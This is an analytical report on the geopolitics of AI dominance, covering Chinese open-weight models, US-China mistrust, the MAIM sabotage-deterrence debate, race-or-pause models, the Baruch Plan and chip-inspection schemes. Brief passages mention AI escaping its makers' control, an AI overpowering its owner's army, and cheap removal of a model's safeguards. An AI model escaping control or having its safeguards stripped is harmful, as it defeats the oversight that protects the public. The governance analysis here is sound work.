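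Xi's offer differs from the entente strategy in that he did not ask anyone to accept a Chinese lead. But Chinese leaders have long promised that their country would never seek hegemony, however strong it became. In 1974 Deng Xiaoping told the United Nations that if China ever became a superpower that bullied others, the world's people should expose it, oppose it and help the Chinese people overthrow it. This promise is better than most because Deng specified who should enforce it, but nobody could enforce it if China had a decisive advantage.

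### Why American officials see a trap

On 20 November 2026 two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. In the foreword, they compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen think AI will be harder to remove, because anyone can download a model, adapt it and pass it on under another name.

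They offer several kinds of evidence that Beijing wants to make other countries dependent. China's State Council has ordered the building of an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". Researchers at a state academy have written about combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Chinese developers are losing a lot of money, and state funds and subsidized compute help keep them operating. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

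The researchers' phrase is weak evidence, however sinister it sounds, because researchers don't set policy. It does fit Di Dongsheng's advice to win foreign customers with cheap models. The licences and the possible restrictions are stronger evidence because they concern what Chinese companies and officials do. A company that is behind has good reason to give its models away, and may lose that reason once it leads.

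The committee's announcement was titled *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*. Howard Lutnick had also used the word "addicted" when talking about selling Nvidia's weaker chips to China, and the White House's AI Action Plan also promotes American AI abroad. Each government wants foreigners to depend on its technology, but describes its own exports as help and the other's as a trap.

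The comparison with Huawei also fails on whether a buyer can be cut off. A hospital in Nairobi that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep using it even if Beijing bans exports. If the hospital uses a closed American model over the internet, it could lose access the day Washington orders the company to end its service. However, the downloaded model would fall behind within months, and the hospital could not easily tell whether its makers had hidden something in it.

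Free models can also harm people who never asked for them. The chairmen report that removing the safeguards from the Chinese company Zhipu's newest model costs only a few thousand dollars. They also cite public reports that an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks this autumn with a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Xi's speech and the House report both treat security as serious, but Xi presents openness as compatible with it.

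Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) reports that the chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build an American open-weight alternative. The chairmen do not speak for the whole government, and in August the Trump administration settled on a voluntary testing scheme that exempted Chinese open-weight models. China Daily's *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026) treats the exemption as an admission that American companies need the models. The exemption could equally mean that officials saw little point in a voluntary test for companies outside their reach.

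### Suspicion of Xi's motives

Some American analysts discount Xi's speech because they remember what followed an earlier one. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, the newsletter's founder, Jordan Schneider, compares it with Xi's defence of open trade at Davos in January 2017. Within weeks of Davos, China began punishing South Korea for hosting an American missile-defence system. Citing fire safety, Chinese authorities closed dozens of stores owned by Lotte, which had provided the land for the system. Disputes with Japan, Australia and India followed. Schneider had also met American AI investors who admired the later speech and wished their own president would say something similar.

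His colleagues considered less hostile explanations. Aqib Zakaria thought Chinese leaders see AI as a normal technology like the internet, which a country can spread widely while keeping its networks secure. If so, Xi may have meant what he said, but he could change his mind after a serious accident. Lily Ottinger had met Chinese researchers who believed in openness because they had learned so much from open-source software. Zakaria also suspected that some companies wanted to stop releasing their models and that Xi was telling them to continue.

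American AI companies are less charitable. In the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra describes a familiar pattern in which China subsidizes an industry, captures the market and then goes after its competitors. Sasha Baker of OpenAI calls open weights a distribution strategy that helps win market share, though she also says Chinese researchers are very talented and open models have an important role. Both companies have a commercial motive for these criticisms, since they lose customers to Chinese open models. Chinese commentators dismissed Amodei's safety warnings as commercially motivated too. The motive is real in both cases, but it doesn't settle whether the arguments are right.

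### Whether repression at home reveals intentions abroad

Chhabra also calls the Party's need for control "insatiable" when he predicts that Beijing will eventually restrict its own open models. Many Americans draw a broader conclusion. They argue that promises to foreigners are easy to make, and that a government shows what it does with unchecked power by how it treats people who cannot resist it. The Party has had such power over its own citizens for decades. In 2022 the United Nations human rights office found that its detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity.

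This is a serious argument, because a country whose rival had a decisive advantage would also be unable to resist. Its weakness is that governments often treat foreigners and citizens differently. Victorian Britain was fairly free at home while it ruled an empire by force, and Amodei's proposed ban on autonomous weapons would protect only Americans. The Party represses people mainly when it thinks they threaten its rule. Most Brazilians pose no such threat, but Taiwan's voters and Chinese dissidents living abroad do.

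Hong Kong provides better evidence, because Beijing made a written promise to outsiders about it. In a 1984 treaty with Britain, China promised that Hong Kong's way of life would stay the same for 50 years after its return in 1997. Hong Kong's economy was nearly a fifth the size of mainland China's in 1997 and less than a thirtieth by 2020. In 2017 a Chinese spokesman said the treaty no longer had practical significance. In 2020 Beijing imposed a security law under which courts have jailed much of the opposition. Chinese officials reply that the law restored order after violent protests and that Hong Kong keeps its own economic and legal system. Americans who doubt Chinese assurances can still cite Hong Kong as a case where a promise weakened as the balance of power shifted, just as Russians can cite NATO.

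Beijing also argues from its rival's domestic conduct. Its State Council publishes an annual report on human rights violations in the United States, including police violence and racism. These reports rarely persuade Americans, who know that their newspapers and courts can expose such abuses, whereas a Chinese newspaper could not investigate Xinjiang. This difference is real, and it gives outsiders better grounds to predict how Americans would be governed under an American lead. It reassures foreigners less about their own treatment, because they cannot vote in American elections.

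### Russia's wish to avoid a monopoly

On 1 September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. People usually quote the line as a statement of ambition. In the same talk, he also said that it would be very undesirable for anyone to gain a monopoly, and that if Russia became the leader it would share its knowledge with the whole world, as it did with nuclear technology. Few people outside Russia remember this benevolent promise.

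Russia has since fallen far behind, and Putin has talked more about independence than about leadership. In November 2023 he called the dominance of foreign AI models in Russia dangerous and unacceptable, and complained that Western models ignored Russian culture. Two years later he said Russia could not let itself depend critically on foreign systems and needed its own language models.

Moscow is more relaxed about Chinese AI. It helped found WAICO, and the Russian bank T-Bank built some of its own models on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. But American sanctions have left Russia few alternatives, and a Russian company can use a downloaded model without anyone's permission, so neither fact shows that Russia trusts Beijing. A Chinese decisive advantage would leave Russia as powerless as an American one, but Russian officials have good reason not to say so while they need China's help.

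### American allies and the fear of being cut off

Allies have less reason than rivals to fear an American attack, but they may still lose access to American technology they depend on. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have let 18 close partners buy advanced AI chips with few restrictions and capped sales to most other countries, including NATO members Poland and Portugal. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply, but Poland had learned that Washington could put it in a lower category without consulting it.

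In 2026 Washington put export controls on Anthropic's newest models. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* reports that the European Union responded by stressing its need for digital sovereignty. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, said his country wanted "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners". Saif Khan, a former American official, expected the controls to make much of the world lean towards Chinese open-weight models. The administration had reasons to keep powerful hacking tools out of the wrong hands, but it was also asking allies to build their economies on American AI. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of that effort, called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive".

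Britain has lost promised access to American technology before. British scientists helped build the first atomic bombs, and in 1944 Franklin Roosevelt agreed with Churchill that full cooperation would continue after the war. Roosevelt died in 1945, and the next year Congress, most of whose members knew nothing of the agreement, banned sharing atomic secrets with any country. Britain built its own bomb, tested it in 1952, and regained American cooperation in 1958. A member of the coalition Amodei proposes might reasonably ask for access to the models themselves, in a form that a later Congress could not take back.

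People in other countries also have limited trust in both powers. In early 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed more than 28,000 adults in 24 countries, as well as Americans. In the median country, 37 percent trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 27 percent trusted China, compared with 53 percent for the European Union. Pew asked about regulation, not dominance, and people may trust the European Union partly because it has no leading AI company to favour. The survey also predates the American controls of 2026 and the newest Chinese models, so the ten-point American lead over China may have changed.

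### India and the Global South

In the same survey, 89 percent of Indians trusted their own government to regulate AI, the highest share of any country surveyed. That government is wary of both powers. It banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020 after a deadly clash on the border with China, and the Biden chip rule would later have limited India's purchases of American chips. In January 2025 India's finance ministry told its staff not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek on office devices, saying that either might expose confidential documents. India is also subsidizing computing power for its own companies so that they can train models in Indian languages.

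Smaller countries cannot hope to build their own frontier models, so they mostly ask for better terms. On 23 November 2026 Barbados and the United Nations held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. When asked, the prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that her government should be able to cut off an AI company's models in an emergency and said that this had to be "a condition of the sale", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). She also thought that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants proposed regional pools of chips to give every country a basic amount of computing power.

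China's offer meets some of these requests better than America's does. A government that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can switch it off at any time. But it still needs the computers, and ChinaTalk noted that the newest Chinese models cost more to use than earlier ones. Joining WAICO doesn't prove that a country trusts Beijing. Indonesia and Brazil have signed, and both do a lot of business with American technology companies. A country that expects China and the United States to compete for its business has good reason to accept help from both.

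### What the middle powers asked for

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, 21 countries and the European Commission issued a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which neither the United States nor China joined. Its backers wanted mandatory testing and shared reports of accidents, and raised the possibility of a UN-backed institution to oversee the most advanced models, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

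The French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a smaller group on 9 November. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain were the first six countries to sign the resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, has a list that also includes Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone. By 23 November Macron counted 18 heads of state and government.

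The developers who signed promised to build ways of shutting down their models, even during training, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories set no limit on how capable a model may become or how far ahead anyone may get. This probably made the text easier for companies to sign, but it also lets a company keep every promise while helping its country gain a decisive advantage.

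| Initiative (2026) | Signatories | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, July | 29 founding countries | no | founder |
| Declaration on AI Opportunity | 35 countries | leader | no |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September | 21 countries and the European Commission | no | no |
| Paris Call, November | 6 countries at first, then 18 leaders | no | no |

(The Declaration on AI Opportunity belongs to Pax Silica, Washington's effort to build a supply chain for chips and AI that relies less on China.)

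In Bridgetown, UN secretary-general António Guterres called more broadly on all countries to develop a common framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight. He told the Security Council the next day that the framework should include common ways to evaluate and verify those risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He worried about companies as well as states, and described AI as causing the biggest transfer of power in human history. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to hold governments to the deadline.

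The United States and China have taken opposite positions on the UN's role in governing AI. An American official told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected centralized control of AI by international bodies. China says that the UN should be the main channel, but it risks little by saying so while Washington blocks the idea. Independent oversight would also require outsiders to examine DeepSeek and Alibaba, and Beijing has not said whether it would allow this.

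The middle powers can bargain with access to their markets. Macron told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before they could sell in a country's market. American and Chinese companies both need foreign customers to pay for their data centres, so a large enough group of buyers could insist on testing, or on Mottley's off switch, but only while the leaders still need their business.

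## What a rival that does not believe the promise can do

While it still has the power to act, a government that doubts the leader's promise can race, steal the leader's work, look for allies, make threats, sabotage the leader's AI or go to war. It would probably first try the options that need fewer resources and carry less risk.

### Catching up, stealing and bargaining

Racing makes sense for a rival that thinks it can keep the gap small. Delaney points out that a country confident of following closely has no need to attack, because the leader would never get far enough ahead to dominate it. The hope of catching up therefore helps to keep the peace, and effective chip controls would remove that hope. But racing is expensive for a country with much less compute, and a rival that hurries is more likely to lose control of its own AI.

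A rival could also steal the model, which would be cheaper than developing its own. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project, and a trained model is much easier to steal than a bomb factory. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman describe the dilemma this creates for Washington. If foreign spies can copy an American superintelligence, the United States gains no lasting lead. If they can't, the rival has lost its safest way of keeping up and has more reason to use force. Tight security also tends to concentrate the work in fewer places, where one attack could destroy more of it.

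A rival, alone or with allies, can also bargain by threatening to withhold something the leader still needs. On 9 October 2025 China announced broad new export controls on rare earths, with case-by-case review of sales for advanced chips and for AI with military uses. Three weeks later Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met, and China suspended the new controls for a year. In turn, the United States suspended a rule that had extended its own export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China's threat won this concession without military force. Such a threat would stop working once the leader found other suppliers, so a rival has some reason to use it early.

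Finally, a rival can try to make the leader's advantage less decisive, for example by building nuclear forces that would survive a first strike. Rendall and colleagues worry that weaker states losing ground might let AI decide when to launch. The Soviet Union partly automated such decisions with its "dead hand" system, designed to retaliate even if an attack had killed Soviet leaders. Giving AI this power might deter the leader, but it would increase everyone's risk from a false alarm.

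### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known argument about sabotage is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. They argue that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance before it succeeded. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, and think it already describes the position of the United States and China.

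Rivals may fear that a state with sole control of superintelligence could design new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and perhaps escape nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, say that American assurances of peaceful use would not reassure Russia. Even a rival that believed the assurances would have to worry that the AI might escape its makers' control. On this view, either kind of rival would disable the project if it could, using anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. A state that foresaw this would see nothing to gain from trying for a monopoly.

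If this is right, the attempt to gain a decisive advantage provokes the attack, so the leader's good intentions hardly matter and a coalition of democracies would face the same danger as a dictator.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. The resemblance is loose, because under MAIM a state acts first instead of waiting to retaliate, as it would under nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and compare MAIM to efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

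They also want to make the danger easier to manage. Governments would say in advance which activities they would not tolerate, above all AI research done without people. They would start with mild interference and go further only if the other side continued. Inspections would gradually replace spying. Delaney therefore separates the prediction that states will behave this way from the recommendation that they should, and a reader can accept either without the other.

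### Whether the rival could see the project and stop it

The threat works only if the rival knows what the leader is building. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold notes that spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter as much and are harder to see. In January 2025, DeepSeek surprised officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations with a strong model built unusually cheaply. A government that relies on the wrong signs could miss a breakthrough, or attack a data centre that was only running an ordinary cloud service.

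Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts put months or years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence, which is long enough for a rival to react. But the rival would have to recognize when that period had begun. Delaney observes that automation increases gradually, so the United States could keep expanding its projects without taking a step dramatic enough to provoke an attack. He adds that vague limits can still deter, since Russia is careful even though it doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead NATO to shoot down one of its aircraft.

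The rival must also be able to do enough damage. Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, doubted that it could. In a critique that Mazarr summarizes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, they argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think hitting far fewer would be enough, because frontier training depends on a small number of enormous sites, poorly protected laboratories and a fragile supply of chips. They are probably right for the next few years. A leader that expected sabotage could spread out its computing or protect it better, though this would slow it down somewhat.

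According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), laboratories would also need to be secure enough to keep their models from terrorists and criminals, but open enough for foreign governments to watch and sabotage them. Few companies would knowingly leave such a gap, and a benevolent leader worried about misuse would want to close it.

### Whether the threat would make the leader stop

Rehman and his co-authors raised a more basic objection. A state that abandons its project to avoid sabotage loses much the same thing as one that goes ahead and is sabotaged, so it may as well try. It might even hurry, because if it finished before anyone attacked, it could then protect itself. They feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia.

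Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts their proposals. Sabotage could still slow a determined racer and force it to spend heavily on protection, and a racer that refused to negotiate would show others what it intended. This is a fair defence of MAIM as a way to buy time, but a less convincing argument that nobody would attempt a monopoly. Preparing to attack civilian data centres could itself raise the risk of a mistake.

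The leader also has to understand why the rival attacked. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. An American president who had never heard of the idea might see Chinese sabotage as an unprovoked act of war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect any such arrangement to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will make dangerous projects easier to run.

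Delaney roughly estimates the probability of each step in the MAIM prediction. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that its attacks will delay the American effort by at least six months. If they do, he gives a 60 percent chance that Washington will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives the MAIM prediction a probability of about 25 percent.

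The same guesses also imply roughly a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) of a very dangerous confrontation, in which China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. In the remaining 58 percent of cases, China either doesn't expect to lose its power, or expects to lose it but fails to cause a serious delay. The exact figures deserve little weight.

### The Manhattan Trap

People who want the United States to race to build superintelligence usually assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival who understands this has good reason to attack before the United States finishes its project. They think Amodei's entente strategy gives China and Russia clear grounds for worry.

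On their account, the leader could avoid a serious risk of war in only three situations:

- The rival has not realized what superintelligence would mean. But then it isn't racing, and the leader has lost its main reason to race.
- The leader hides its progress. This would be very hard, because the project would need huge amounts of electricity, chips and skilled staff.
- The rival thinks it has a good chance of winning. But then the race is so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety.

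If the beliefs that justify racing are true, a loss of control is also more likely. A state could gain a decisive advantage only if its AI improved too fast for others to catch up, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. An AI able to overpower the world's strongest armies could also overpower its owner's army.

The argument works best against people who race out of fear. Someone who wants a monopoly in order to do good with it might be happy to learn that the rival isn't competing, and would still have a reason to build. But their plan would depend on Beijing ignoring it, even though Americans have discussed it in public for years.

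Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state would hold back if it expected the other to. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. If racing alone were worth 9, that chance would have to be more than one in two, and if it were worth more than 10, the state would race whatever its rival did. Their hopeful conclusion therefore depends on a low payoff for racing alone, and a government confident that it could control its AI would expect a higher one.

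### Models of the choice to race or pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) builds this disagreement into a model of two states that each choose to race or pause. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe for both, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The model produces four possible situations, depending on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad a catastrophe would be, and how sure the states are about what superintelligence requires.

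| Their name for it | What the leader does | What the rival does | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | pauses | pauses | both think catastrophe much worse than losing |
| Trust | pauses if the rival will | pauses if the leader will | each fears pausing alone |
| Subversion | pauses | races | the rival sees a chance to overtake a careful leader |
| Preemption | races | races | fear of losing outweighs fear of catastrophe |

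A simplified example shows how the winner's gains affect the decision to race. Two equally matched states each value a safe victory at 1 and a defeat at 0. If both pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning, so pausing is worth 0.5. If only one races, in this example it is certain to get there first, with an 85 percent chance of a safe victory and a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. Racing is then the better choice unless the state considers catastrophe more than about 2.3 times as bad as victory is good. If the loser could expect to keep a benefit of 0.3, pausing would be worth 0.65 and the threshold would fall to about 1.3.

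A promise to share the benefits could therefore make the race less attractive, but only if both states believed it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result for companies. If the winner takes nearly everything, firms race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off on average, and a large enough agreed share for the losers removes that pressure. In the same model, inspections slow the race at first but make the final stage, when someone might try to break out, less stable.

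Roussel and colleagues also find that states race more readily when they are sure what it takes to build superintelligence, and that nearly equal states are the most tempted to race. Planners who announce that victory is close and will be final may therefore encourage the race they fear. The model partly supports Amodei's wish for a wide lead, but in the Subversion case, a leader that used its lead to be careful could still face a racing rival.

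### The American atomic monopoly and other precedents

Until 1949, only the United States had atomic weapons. Some people urged it to use force to keep that monopoly, but no president took this advice. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic America would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make such weapons. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control.

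The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had the bomb, partly out of moral reluctance and partly because it was too weak. It had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and fifty in mid-1948. An American military study in 1949 estimated that attacking 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent but would not by itself force a surrender. The Soviet army might also have overrun western Europe in response. American officials also thought they had more time before the Soviets built a bomb. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for one.

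The American nuclear monopoly is a reassuring precedent mainly about how the leading state behaves. Stalin did not trust the Americans, but he did not attack them either. He refused the Baruch Plan, sped up his own programme, used stolen designs and kept a large army in Europe. A rival with options like these has little need for a desperate war. But the monopoly was not a decisive advantage, so we cannot infer from it what a rival would do when facing one.

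Later governments did attack other countries' nuclear programmes, but they chose targets that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. In 1963 the Kennedy administration considered acting against China's programme and raised the idea with Moscow. It got no encouragement and did nothing, and China tested a bomb the next year. A Chinese strike on American data centres would be far riskier than any of these. The most worrying precedent is Japan, which attacked the United States in 1941 after Washington cut off its oil, even though many Japanese leaders doubted they could win a long war.

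Rendall and colleagues give reasons to expect restraint over AI. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, sabotage may not work, and it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over research that looks harmless. They think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could also become more dangerous.

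RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash likewise conclude in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* that war is unlikely. They find that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on advanced AI than to prevent another state's. If so, the rival should worry about a leader that already has the technology and wants to stop others from getting it. A pivotal act would involve stopping others in this way.

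### What China has done so far

China has mostly chosen less drastic options, such as open models, WAICO and pressure over rare earths. Americans also suspect theft. Distillation is one point of dispute, and in 2024 prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI secrets while secretly working with Chinese companies.

There is no public evidence that China has sabotaged an American AI project or officially threatened to. Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that neither China nor the United States was behaving as MAIM predicts, and that Chinese experts did not think China was approaching a moment of profound disadvantage. In their October paper, Rendall and colleagues still thought China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

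China has prepared for other kinds of sabotage. In February 2024, American and allied security agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had entered American energy, water, transport and communications networks, in some cases at least five years earlier, apparently so they could disrupt them in a crisis. Beijing denied the accusation. Successful sabotage of a training run might look like an ordinary fault, so outsiders could miss it.

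Beijing's restraint therefore does not prove trust. If American AI began to pull ahead quickly and visibly, Chinese leaders could no longer doubt the danger or count on catching up, and only the fear of war would hold them back.

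## What could make the promise credible

The closest historical precedent for what the AI planners have in mind is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to give up its atomic monopoly on certain terms.

### The Baruch Plan

The American offer began with the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer did much to shape. Oppenheimer and his fellow advisers doubted that inspectors could police national atomic industries, because the same plants can make fuel for power stations and for bombs. They wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines, run the dangerous plants, and spread those plants among many countries. This arrangement did not depend on anyone's good intentions, because a government that seized the plants on its soil would give everyone else clear warning, and its rivals could seize the plants on theirs.

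President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the United Nations in June. Baruch kept the proposed authority but insisted that violators face certain punishment and that no veto could protect them. The United States would not stop making bombs or dispose of its existing ones until the system was working. In July Truman told Baruch that America should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm against it.

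Under the plan, the Soviet Union would therefore take the larger risk first. It would have to abandon its own bomb programme and let foreigners survey its territory for uranium, while the United States kept its bombs and had a large say in deciding when the system was working. Even after scrapping the bombs, Americans would know how to build more. The Soviet Union would also have to accept punishment, without a veto, from an authority in which America's friends could outvote it. That July, during the talks, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll.

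Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, understood the Soviet view. He asked the president to imagine that Russia had the atomic monopoly and offered to share its knowledge at some indefinite date of its own choosing. Wallace thought Americans would react much as the Russians had. Truman dismissed him in September, after Wallace publicly criticized the administration's Soviet policy.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, had answered Baruch within days with a plan that put disarmament before controls. Every state would promise never to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy its stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Governments would work out controls separately, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had any stocks to destroy. The Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb, and nobody could have checked.

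Baruch pressed for a vote before the end of the year. On 30 December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved his plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then stalled in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Historians disagree about whether better terms would have worked. David Holloway, author of the standard history of the Soviet bomb, thinks Stalin was determined to build a bomb whatever the Americans offered. Barton Bernstein blamed both governments, arguing that neither would take the risks the other needed it to take. In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the episode for lessons about AI. They found that radical plans for control can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone, but that some of this support is tenuous or cynical, and that secrecy probably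 does harm. Stalin would probably have refused any terms that included real inspection. But the actual terms gave him respectable reasons to refuse, so the Americans never learned whether he would have refused a fairer offer.

### Shares of future wealth

The easiest promise for a leader to make is to share the money. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a Windfall Clause, a contract in which an AI company agrees in advance to give away part of extraordinarily large profits. In their illustrative schedule, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent of profits between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything above that.

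If world output were $100 trillion and a company made $5 trillion in a year, it would owe $809 billion. Divided equally among eight billion people, that is about $100 each. China's share would be roughly $140 billion, less than 1 percent of its economy.

A rival could read the contract and the company's audited accounts, but American courts would have to enforce the contract, and Congress could forbid payments to an adversary. In 2022 the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion belonging to Russia's central bank. Companies also change their own arrangements. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. When it restructured in 2025, it abolished the caps and instead gave the nonprofit about a quarter of the company's shares. The nonprofit may have gained from this change, but the people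 it was meant to benefit had no vote on it.

The leader could make its promise more credible by giving the rival something valuable in advance that it can keep at home. Advanced chips would be ideal because Washington could not easily take them back, but the coalition plans would deny China those chips. A transfer of this kind would also not resolve a government's objection to being ruled.

### Seats and vetoes in a joint project

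Another idea is to build the most powerful AI in one international project, sometimes called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory, and to give the rival a seat in it. Countries that lead in a technology have sometimes shared control of it. When the United States set up Intelsat, a consortium for communications satellites, in 1964, an American company held about 61 percent of it. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped each member at 40 percent of the board's votes. But mostly American allies and neutral countries joined, while the Soviet Union stayed out and founded a competitor, Intersputnik.

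A seat with a veto is the best way to reassure a rival that fears the outcome even if everyone keeps their word, because the rival could block an outcome it could not accept. But if the data centre is in Nevada, American soldiers can take it over whatever the voting rules are. Oppenheimer's remedy would be to put some of the data centres in China and encrypt the model so that it runs only when both governments supply a key.

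China could then check where the machines were and whether anyone was using its key, but not what the American staff had learned. A uranium plant stays where it is, but engineers can go home and build a second model from memory, and the United States has more chips than China to build it with. Washington would have the same worry about Chinese staff, and would probably have to give up most of its lead on the day the project opened.

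### Inspecting the chips

Large-scale training needs many thousands of specialized chips, and only a few factories can make the best ones. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described how to use this:

1. Inspectors track advanced chips from the factory, so that nobody can assemble a large hidden stock.
2. While a model trains, the chips occasionally save a fingerprint of its weights.
3. The developer gives inspectors a record of the training data and the steps it took.
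4. Inspectors rerun a few of those steps and check that the results match the fingerprints.

A developer that had secretly trained a different model could not easily fake a record that passed the check. In a 2025 study, Mauricio Baker and colleagues listed six largely independent ways to check compliance, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programmes, but warned that some of the technology had not yet been built or properly tested. MIRI's draft treaty would start by making countries register any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

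Inspection lets a rival see what the leader is doing now, but the leader could still expel the inspectors later, so the value of inspection depends on how much warning it gives. Suppose that building a superintelligence would take 14 months using all of China's chips, and that inspectors would notice a forbidden American project after one month.

| American compute relative to China's | Time the United States would need | Warning China would get |
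|---|---|---|
| 7 times | 2 months | 1 month |
| 3 times | 4.7 months | 3.7 months |
| equal | 14 months | 13 months |

These numbers are invented, apart from the sevenfold ratio, which is Dan Wang's estimate. They show that the same rules would not make both countries equally safe. For China to have a year's warning, the United States would have to lock up or destroy most of its advantage in chips, as well as promise not to use it. Better algorithms would also reduce every figure in the table.

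The Cold War's most intrusive inspections had a similar limit. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. The United States left the treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of cheating. By then the old missiles had been gone for almost three decades, so neither side could immediately threaten the other with them. A company can retrain a deleted model much faster than a country can rebuild its missiles, and if the company only promised to switch the model off, it can turn it back on.

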